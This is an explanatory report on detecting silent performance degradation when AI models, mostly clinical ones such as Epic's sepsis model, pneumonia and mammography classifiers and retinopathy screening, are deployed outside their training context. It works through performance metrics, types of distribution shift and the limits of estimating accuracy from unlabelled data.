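# Detecting Silent Performance Degradation When AI Is Deployed Far from Its Training Context

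## Silent degradation: what it means and how performance is measured

Silent performance degradation is a fall in a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) model's performance that produces no error message and does not show up in routine feedback. The model keeps returning answers in the usual format and at the usual speed, but more of them are wrong. This is a risk wherever people use a model on cases unlike those its developers trained and tested it on, such as when a second hospital uses a model that reads X-rays, or when people use a chatbot in a language that made up little of its training text.

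*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) says that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", whereas one might hope that ordinary software would issue a warning when it receives unexpected inputs. Machine-learning systems fail this way because a trained model computes an output for any input of the right shape. An X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner is still a grid of numbers, so the program processes it without raising an error.

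Degradation is a risk, not a certainty. Vela and colleagues found degradation over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* cites this often-quoted result but warns against reading it as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

### Three conditions

A model's source population is the people or data that developers built and tested it on. Its target population is the people or data it is now used on. Degradation is silent when the model performs worse on its target population than it did on its source population, its outputs still look normal, and the correct answers (labels) do not arrive in time to show the decline.

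Silent degradation differs from a crash in that the output still looks normal. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it built, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. If a computer runs out of memory, the algorithm produces nothing and the technical staff get an automatic email. When scans stopped reaching two of the algorithms, their weekly run counts dropped to zero and the team noticed. But an algorithm can also finish its run and outline the wrong region of the image. That run is technically a success, so a person has to look at the image to catch the mistake.

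Services that supply large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have the same problem. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of their faults, classes a fault as silent if the service returns the standard web code for success and passes every health check while, for instance, dropping part of a conversation or substituting a cheaper model. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, grades failures by how long they take to detect. Some trigger an alert within minutes, people find others within hours or days, and an audit or a complaint exposes the silent ones weeks or months later.

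The related term "silent failure" is narrower. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses it for a single wrong prediction with a high confidence score, which is the probability a model assigns to its own prediction. A model can make such errors even when its performance hasn't declined, whereas silent degradation concerns the error rate across a population.

It also differs from drift, the engineers' word for a change in the statistical make-up of incoming data. As Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, point out, some shifts in the data lower performance and others do not. A hospital that starts to see younger patients has drift; whether the model now errs more often is a separate question. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard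 for AI-Based Digital Health*, accordingly propose separate tests for the two. One asks whether the data have changed. The other asks whether

M(before) − M(after) > τ,

where M is a chosen measure of performance and τ is the loss that users are prepared to tolerate. A team can look for a change in the inputs using the inputs alone. To compute M it needs labels.

A model may also perform poorly at a new hospital because it was never good. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that a poor result at an outside hospital reflects both how well the model predicts for the kind of patient its developers had in mind and how far the outside patients differ from that kind. One way to separate these factors is to weight the outside patients so that as a group they resemble the development data, then score the model again. If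 the score recovers, the difference in patients explains the drop. If it stays low, the model may have fitted chance patterns in its training data, or the link between patients' characteristics and their outcomes may differ between the two places.

In Dutch registry data on deaths after a heart-valve procedure, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that poor overall results hid subgroups in which the model performed as well as it had originally, and that acceptable overall results hid subgroups in which it performed badly. Their analysis requires labels from the outside hospital, so it can explain a drop in performance only where someone can already measure it.

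### Why the right answers are missing

Labels take expert time to produce. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. The usual way to check an AI tool was to compare its output by hand with the written radiology report afterwards, and one interviewee had done this work unpaid. Ten were not monitoring at all, largely because their projects had not got beyond an early evaluation. Some systems have a button that lets radiologists agree or disagree with the AI. One interviewee objected that users tend to "click the errors rather than the normals", which means that a tally of these clicks does not measure the error rate.

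Other labels come late. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in clinical use at one large health-care organisation. Outcomes typically took 24 to 72 hours to be recorded for a model that predicted transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnosis in a specialist clinic. Cancer screening outcomes take longer. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) traced 18 breast cancers that were found a median of 239 days after a negative screening mammogram at an American hospital. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, a randomised trial of AI-supported screening, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted missed cancers for up to two years after a woman's last scheduled screen. The same fall in performance might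 therefore go unseen for a few days in an intensive-care model and for a year or more in a mammography model.

Some labels never become available. Ambinder and colleagues took outcomes from their own institution's records, so a woman whose cancer was found at another hospital could be counted as healthy. In other cases, the system's own action prevents the outcome from occurring. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and other industries, some of whom described this problem. For example, a recommender that shows a customer one item yields no data on how the customer would have responded to another.

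The shortage of labels can be worst where the case for using AI is strongest. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* reports proposals to use AI where radiologists are scarce, especially in low- and middle-income countries, but radiologists are also the experts who would supply the labels. *Multimodal medical diagnosis*, a review of models that combine medical images with text, found no prospective tests of these models in clinics in such countries.

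Automation can produce the same gap in a rich health system. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that an AI tool reports as normal, the customary audits of disagreements between readers stop too. It suggests that radiologists keep reading a random sample of those X-rays. Whether degradation is silent therefore depends as much on how people check a model's output as on the model itself.

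### Measuring performance at Hospital A

Performance is a number computed from labelled cases, and there are several such numbers, which can move separately. Take an imaginary Hospital A, the source population for a model that detects some illness. It has 1,000 patients whose true condition is known, 500 of them ill. The model flags 400 of the ill and 100 of the healthy. A confusion matrix sets these counts out:

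| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 400 (true negatives) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Four common measures follow from it:

- Sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the model flags: 400/500 = 0.8.
- Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged: 400/500 = 0.8.
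- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are ill: 400/500 = 0.8.
- Accuracy, the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly: (400 + 400)/1,000 = 0.8.

They agree only because half the patients are ill and the model errs equally often on the ill and the healthy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) stresses that sensitivity and specificity start from the true condition, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. PPV starts from the model's flag, which the doctor can see.

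Performance measures can diverge widely, as the mammography data show. At the tool's highest alert level, Ambinder and colleagues found a PPV of 13.6% in women with no earlier breast procedure, 5.5% in women who had had breast surgery and 4.9% in women with a metal marker left by a biopsy. Cancer was about equally common in the three groups. The tool raised false alarms more than twice as often in the latter two groups. Its sensitivity did not fall significantly (49.4% with no earlier procedure, 42.9% after surgery and 40.0% with a marker), but this comparison is weak because those groups contained only 21 and 20 cancers.

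Most models compute a score for each patient, often an estimated probability of illness, and flag everyone whose score reaches an alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms, so the choice should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each operation on a malignant tumour. Among 894 women, that threshold flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.64.

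The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell them apart and 1 for perfect ranking. Hospital A's patients form 500 × 500 = 250,000 such pairs. The model flags only the ill patient in 160,000 pairs (400 × 400), which it ranks correctly, and only the healthy patient in 10,000 (100 × 100), which it ranks incorrectly. In the other 80,000, both patients fall on the same side of the threshold, so the flags do not show which one has the higher score. The AUROC must then lie between 0.64 and 0.96, and counting each of these 80,000 pairs as a half gives 0.8.

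Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and what happens. Suppose the model gives each of the 500 flagged patients at Hospital A a 0.8 probability of illness and each of the other 500 a 0.2 probability. The model is well calibrated, because 80% of the flagged patients and 20% of the others are ill. Its confidence score is 0.8 for every patient, since a 0.2 probability of illness is a 0.8 probability of health, and it is right 80% of the time. If the two probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01 instead, with the threshold at 0.5, the flags, accuracy and AUROC would not change, but the confidence would be far too high.

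Real models can also rank patients well while their probabilities are poorly calibrated. In the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, ADNEX ranked tumours well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of them were malignant than its probabilities implied. In the first six months of use, the AUROC of Kopanitsa's intensive-care model barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means that the probabilities are too extreme. Someone monitoring only the AUROC would have seen little sign of a problem until later, when the AUROC fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71. In the imaging model, however, the AUROC had already fallen from 0.86 to 0.83 in those first months, and it ended at 0.79.

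### A change of place and a change over time

Kopanitsa could describe these declines because each system had a record of good performance in the same organisation. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes this kind of change, which happens over time within one environment, from the change a model undergoes when it moves to another environment. The paper notes that both are mathematically a comparison of two sets of data. In practice they differ greatly, because a new site may have no earlier period of good performance to compare with.

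Many monitoring methods assume that data from an earlier period are available for comparison. According to Guan and colleagues, the standard approach when labels are absent is to compare a model's recent outputs with its earlier ones. The Mayo Clinic team bases its alarm limits for run counts on counts from previous years. The early warnings that Kopanitsa identified, such as a growing share of missing inputs and data arriving later than before, are also changes relative to a site's own past.

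Suppose Hospital A's model moves to a new hospital, where it is right 60% of the time from the first day. Its accuracy is 0.2 lower than at Hospital A but stays steady at the new hospital. Each month's inputs and flags look like the last month's, so a monitor for change over time has nothing to detect. The remaining reference is Hospital A, but a comparison with it will pick up every difference between the two sites, including the age of the patients, the make of the scanner and the way doctors write their notes, whether or not it affects accuracy.

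Local validation, a test on labelled cases from the place where people will use the model, would supply the missing starting point. A team that skips this test and uses the first month's unlabelled output as its baseline will treat degraded performance as normal.

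## Documented failures after a change of setting, and how each came to light

For each documented failure, this section describes what changed between the old setting and the new one, how far performance fell, what revealed the fall, and whether a signal that needs no labels could have revealed it sooner. The first failures stayed hidden until researchers collected labels, but a nurse could see the last one on the day it happened.

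### The Epic Sepsis Model, version 1

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes patient-record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold, staff who open the patient's chart see an alert. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

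Epic's documentation put the AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, 2026) combined three outside studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70.

The earliest of the three studies, from the University of Michigan in 2021, found an AUROC of 0.63 in 38,455 cases. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its flags were correct. Another Michigan study, in 2024, found an AUROC of 0.62. The remaining study, from 2023, found AUROCs from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, so a validation at one hospital would have been a poor guide to performance at the others. Sepsis was most common at the two hospitals with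 the lowest AUROCs, at about 12% of cases, and least common at the two with the highest, at 4.0% and 4.8%.

The change of patients may explain only part of the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists other likely reasons. Epic had scored the model against a non-clinical definition of sepsis, and the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate in a test without giving the doctor new information.

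Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined when the model issued alerts in two county emergency departments in Houston. The health system had switched the model on in December 2022, more than a year after the first Michigan results. In 145,885 visits in 2023, at Epic's recommended threshold of 6, the model flagged 2,253 of the 5,433 patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay. Half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%.

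In each of these studies, researchers found the problem by reviewing patient records to determine who had had sepsis and, in Houston, when it began. Counting alerts would not have revealed it. In Houston, the model raised an alert in 4.9% of visits and 3.7% of patients had sepsis, so the total looked reasonable, but most of the alerts were for the wrong patients.

Monitoring the timing of the alerts might have worked better. A hospital can compare the time of each alert with the time of the first antibiotic order without deciding who had sepsis. If many alerts came after the order, that would suggest the model was following the doctors' decisions. This is an inference from the Houston data; Ostermayer and colleagues did not test such a monitor.

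Patel and colleagues found that Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, did about as well in outside studies (AUROC 0.79) as in Epic's own (0.80). The AUROC of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index fell from 0.89 in the company's studies to 0.76 in outside ones, but two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients. The third, of 215,731 people aged 65 or older, found an AUROC of 0.82.

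### Version 2, and what happens when a hospital copies a threshold

Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can fine-tune it, which means adjusting its parameters on their own past records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then followed the new version at four American health systems, starting when each one switched it on. The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters, and all four systems had fine-tuned the model first. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, but its performance varied a good deal:

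| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

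A hospital that copies another's alert threshold can end up missing more cases or raising more false alarms. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases, while Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan had used 37, it would have received no alerts for patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36. Its sensitivity would have dropped below 60%, by an amount that depends on how many patients with sepsis had scores in that range. Emory would have caught more than 60% of its cases with a threshold of 14, but it would also have had many more false alarms.

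A threshold that is too low would be easier to notice than one that is too high, because staff soon complain when alerts fill their screens. A threshold that is too high produces fewer alerts, which staff may well welcome, and the patients it misses look like any others until someone checks their records.

One reason for the spread is that the score is not a probability of sepsis, so a score of 37 has no fixed meaning. Each health system had also fine-tuned its own copy of the model. The patients differed too. At Emory, 71.5% of the cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan, and Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during their stay.

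The AUROC does not reflect another difference between the sites. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is not yet available. The model could therefore give no usable warning for patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and without that result. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of their calculations, although they made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. Counting these patients as missed cases would lower a sensitivity of 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital can anticipate this risk without labels by counting how many patients still have no blood count result after an hour.

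*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, without fine-tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals. Staff did not see the model's scores, so its alerts could not influence whom doctors treated and therefore who counted as having sepsis. Across 31,951 hospital stays, the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation gave a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the same threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and at least 60% at the other three systems.

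Tuttle and colleagues also found that the AUROC was 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they scored the predictions hour by hour. The usual method of counting by stay takes a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. When they counted by prediction, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that compares its own AUROC with a published figure can therefore see a drop that isn't real, or miss one that is, because the two teams counted differently.

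According to Epic, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

The sepsis studies measured a shortfall in performance but could only suggest reasons for it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested a cause by experiment in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. These were research models that no clinic used.

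A network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The drop is statistically significant, although the Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

The AUROC of 0.931 was already misleading. The same network had an AUROC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It scored higher on the two sets combined because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. AUROC measures how often a network ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. In most of these pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital.

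Zech and colleagues tested this shortcut by ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image, but most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital.

They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut raised the score at the training hospitals but lowered it in Indiana, so a developer who tested only at the training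 hospitals would have picked the worse model.

Labelled X-rays from Indiana revealed the fall in performance. A check on the inputs would have raised an alarm at once, because the network trained to identify hospitals recognised 95.6% of Indiana's X-rays. But the same check would also have raised an alarm for a network trained only on the NIH's X-rays, whose AUROC was 0.750 on NIH X-rays and 0.725 on Indiana's, a difference well within chance. Breaking down the original network's AUROC of 0.931 by training hospital would have given a better warning. This takes no labels from the new site, and would have shown that the figure was inflated before the network was used elsewhere.

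Later studies found similar falls, though not everywhere. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, trained a separate network on each of four large X-ray collections and tested each network on all four. On X-rays from Stanford Hospital, the network trained on the NIH collection had an average AUROC of 0.68 over eight findings, against 0.80 for the network trained at Stanford. The Stanford network showed hardly any loss on the other three collections, where its AUROC was 0.79, 0.79 and 0.82.

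The problem recurred during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that networks for detecting the disease on X-rays were accurate on images from sources they had trained on but poor on images from others, because they could pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned. Performance can also drop within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that one COVID-19 model had an AUROC of 0.76 on its first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection ended about eleven months later.

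### Recall rates in breast screening

In breast screening, human readers judge the same images at the same time as the AI, which provides a comparison that the sepsis and pneumonia cases lacked. In British screening services, two readers examine each mammogram and recall the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. A service can compute its recall rate, the share of women called back, within days, long before it knows which cancers it missed.

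Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past screens from five British services. The system found more of the cancers than the first human reader (sensitivity 0.541 against 0.437), and its specificity was close to the reader's. These sensitivities look low because the study also counted cancers found up to 39 months after the screen.

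From November 2023 to February 2024 the team ran the system at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using images that were about eight years old. After two weeks the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one of the two services involved and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Of the 3,678 women covered in this period, the AI would have recalled roughly 440 and the first readers about 175.

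The team caught this quickly because they had planned for it. Outcomes were not yet available, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in, and they had decided beforehand that the AI's rate should not exceed the first reader's by more than two percentage points. After they raised the threshold, the human recall rate was 4.7% at both services. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, just meeting the target, and to 10% at the second, missing it.

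Only the threshold was wrong, because the system ranked mammograms as well in the new images as in the old ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both when the team defined cancer the same way. Differences between mammography machines partly explain the problem. Among the older images, the AI's recall rate was 10.9% for a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% for the model it replaced. Human readers had also come to recall women less often over the eight years, and the mix of women had changed.

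At one Scottish screening service, four mammography machines of the same model received a software upgrade on different dates. The recall rate of a commercial AI tool, which nobody had altered, jumped on each machine when that machine was upgraded, and roughly tripled overall. The human first readers' recall rate stayed in much the same range. Researchers discovered this later, while testing the tool on stored images, when they matched the jumps to the software version recorded in the image files. A monthly chart of each machine's recall rate would have shown the change and would not have required any labels.

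Comparing the AI's recall rate with the human readers' makes it informative. If more of the women had had cancer, the readers should have recalled more of them too. The comparison is an imperfect control, though, because a change of machine could shift both rates together. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports on research led by William Lotter, which found that a mammography machine's settings influence radiologists as well as AI.

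A recall rate also does not show whether the AI is recalling the right women. If it begins to miss some cancers and recalls an equal number of additional healthy women, the rate stays the same. Labels would show this, but they accumulate slowly. The London study found 73 cancers among 9,266 women. Because there were so few cancers and the results fluctuated from week to week, Kelly and colleagues could not track the system's accuracy closely.

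Tuberculosis programmes face the same threshold problem between countries. X-ray software gives each chest image a score, and the best threshold depends on the local population, including how many people have lungs scarred by earlier tuberculosis. When the World Health Organization recommended such software in 2021, it also published a toolkit to help countries set the threshold from local data. Setting it requires laboratory tests for tuberculosis in some of the people screened, which the programme has to pay for before it can rely on the scores.

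### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

In the cases so far, the model's output did not show that anything was wrong. Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes, could also reject a photograph as too poor to assess. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the software in use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. Clinics with limited resources could not always produce photographs of the quality the software required.

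Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the software had been 90% accurate in the laboratory. Google hoped to cut Thai patients' wait for a diagnosis from up to ten weeks to ten minutes, but poor images and slow internet connections hindered the software's use in the clinics.

The disease was the same here, but the photographs were taken and sent under different conditions. Beede and colleagues interviewed and observed people working with the software, so their study gives no figure for any loss of accuracy. But the problem was visible without labels, because the nurse who had just taken the photograph saw it rejected while the patient was still there. A clinic can also count its rejections from the first day and compare the count with those of other clinics.

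The software later did well in a larger Thai study of 7,651 patients, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so silent errors had little chance to build up. The 2,412 patients referred to specialists included people whose photographs the software could not grade.

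Unusable photographs have also been a problem outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in Philadelphia, where photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. Here too, the problem varied with the setting, and staff could count the unusable photographs without needing a diagnosis.

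A stricter quality threshold rejects more photographs, so more patients have to be photographed again or travel to a specialist. If a clinic relaxes the threshold to spare them the trouble, some of those rejections may become wrong answers, which are much harder to count.

A quality check also detects only the defects its designers anticipated. At Mount Sinai, the archive stored portable X-rays from the emergency department with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, after a network had learned to distinguish the emergency department's X-rays from the wards' perfectly. Until then, no check had prevented their pneumonia networks from scoring the reversed images as usual.

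## What unlabeled data can and cannot reveal about accuracy

A recall rate does not show how many cancers an AI is finding, and neither would a more sophisticated analysis of the same unlabelled mammograms on its own. To estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases, an analyst has to assume something about how the new population differs from the old one, and different assumptions can give very different estimates from the same data.

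### Three kinds of shift

Let x be everything the model receives about a patient, y the patient's true condition, and p_s and p_t probabilities in the source and target populations.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each condition, given the inputs, stays the same:

p_t(x) ≠ p_s(x), but p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x).

Suppose a hospital takes over a geriatric ward, so that more of its patients are over 80. If an 80-year-old with a given set of test results is as likely to have sepsis as before, the change is covariate shift.

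In prevalence shift, the share of patients with each condition changes, but patients with the same condition look the same as before:

p_t(y) ≠ p_s(y), but p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y).

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from a year when 0.1% of patients had the disease. The following January, it flags 5% of patients. An outbreak may have made pneumonia more common, but the disease still looks the same on an X-ray.

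In concept shift, the same inputs now carry a different chance of each condition:

p_t(y|x) ≠ p_s(y|x).

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) found an example in American insurance records, described in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*. They trained models to predict whether a patient would have an inpatient consultation in the next three months. In 2019, the share of patients with congestive heart failure who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, around the time that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, stopped paying for these consultations. A patient whose record looked the same as it had the year before could now have a different chance of having a consultation.

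These definitions overlap. Lipton and colleagues point out that if a cough were the model's only input, an epidemic would raise the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia. Prevalence shift therefore usually changes p(y|x) too, but only in a way that an analyst can calculate from the new prevalence of each condition.

### Why the data do not determine accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that the problem has no general solution without an assumption of this sort. Their argument is generous to the analyst. It grants full knowledge of p_s(x,y), as if the source hospital had supplied unlimited labelled cases, and full knowledge of p_t(x), as if the target hospital had supplied unlimited unlabelled ones. If f(x) is the model's answer for inputs x, its accuracy at the target hospital is

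accuracy = Σ p_t(x) × p_t(y = f(x) | x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. In words, take each kind of patient, find the chance that the model's answer is right for that kind, and average over the target hospital's patients. The analyst knows p_t(x) and f(x), but not p_t(y|x). Nothing in the data restricts p_t(y|x), because p_s(x,y) describes a different population and p_t(x) contains no diagnoses.

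Suppose two versions of p_t(y|x) are still possible. Garg and colleagues construct a model that answers "healthy" for every kind of patient who is more likely to be ill in the first version than in the second, and "ill" for every kind who is less likely to be. This model makes more errors if the first version is true than if the second is. The analyst has the same data either way, so cannot tell which error rate is the real one. An analyst can therefore work out the accuracy of every possible model only if the assumptions narrow p_t(y|x) down to a single possibility. Someone who knew that much could also build the best possible model for the new hospital, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the ideal predictor.

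Therefore, no estimator works for every kind of shift. An estimator uses the labelled source data, the unlabelled target data and the model to estimate the model's accuracy on the target data. If two situations have the same inputs but different true accuracies, the estimator gives the same number for both and is wrong in at least one. More unlabelled cases would not help, because the proof holds even with an unlimited supply.

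### The same flags at Hospital B

The model from the imaginary Hospital A flagged 500 of 1,000 patients there, and its sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value (PPV) were all 0.8. Hospital B runs it on 1,000 of its own patients, and it flags 320. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the flag captures all the information in the inputs about the illness, so x has only two values, flagged and unflagged.

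Under covariate shift, 80% of flagged patients and 20% of unflagged patients are ill, as at Hospital A. So 256 of the 320 flagged patients and 136 of the 680 unflagged patients are ill. The PPV is still 0.8, but the model catches only 256 of the 392 ill patients, a sensitivity of about 0.65.

Under prevalence shift, the model still flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so only a prevalence of 20% would produce 320 flags among 1,000 patients. At that prevalence, the model flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 160 of the 800 healthy ones. Sensitivity is still 0.8, but the PPV has fallen to 0.5.

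| Assumption | Ill and flagged | Ill and unflagged | Share ill | PPV | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 256 | 136 | 39% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence shift | 160 | 40 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Concept shift (one possibility) | 120 | 200 | 32% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

In every row the model flags 320 patients and leaves 680 unflagged, so Hospital B's unlabelled data fit all three rows equally well. But in the first row, the hospital has almost twice as many ill patients as in the second, and the model misses 136 of them. In the second, half the flags are false alarms. The third is one of many possibilities that concept shift allows. Its number of flags equals its number of ill patients, which might reassure anyone who compared the two totals. Without further restrictions, both PPV and accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1.

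Accuracy is 0.8 in the first two rows because Hospital A's model was right for 80% of patients in each group, whether flagged, unflagged, ill or healthy. If Hospital B could rule out everything except the assumptions behind those two rows, it would know the accuracy but not the PPV. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about what an analyst can guarantee for every possible model.

The Hospital B example conflicts with a detail in Garg and colleagues' illustration. They suppose that the inputs of each class follow a bell curve and that the two curves overlap. They state that covariate shift and prevalence shift then imply different error rates for every model, but the last step of their derivation contains a sign error. With the sign corrected, the two rates usually differ but can coincide, as they do at Hospital B. The illustration's main point still holds. Richer inputs would not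 reveal which assumption is correct, because the whole distribution of x, and not just the number of flags, can be identical under both.

### Recovering performance when an assumption holds

The theorem places no restrictions on p_t(y|x), but the nature of a disease does not change between hospitals. If an analyst has good grounds for assuming covariate shift or prevalence shift, unlabelled data are enough to estimate accuracy.

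For covariate shift, the method is importance weighting. The analyst scores the model on the labelled source cases but counts each case p_t(x)/p_s(x) times, so that the source patients as a group resemble the target patients. Flagged patients make up 32% of Hospital B's patients and 50% of Hospital A's, so each flagged patient from Hospital A counts 0.32/0.5 = 0.64 times and each unflagged one counts 0.68/0.5 = 1.36 times. Applying these weights to Hospital A's 400 true positives, 100 false positives, 100 false negatives and 400 true negatives gives 256, 64, 136 and 544, the first row of the table.

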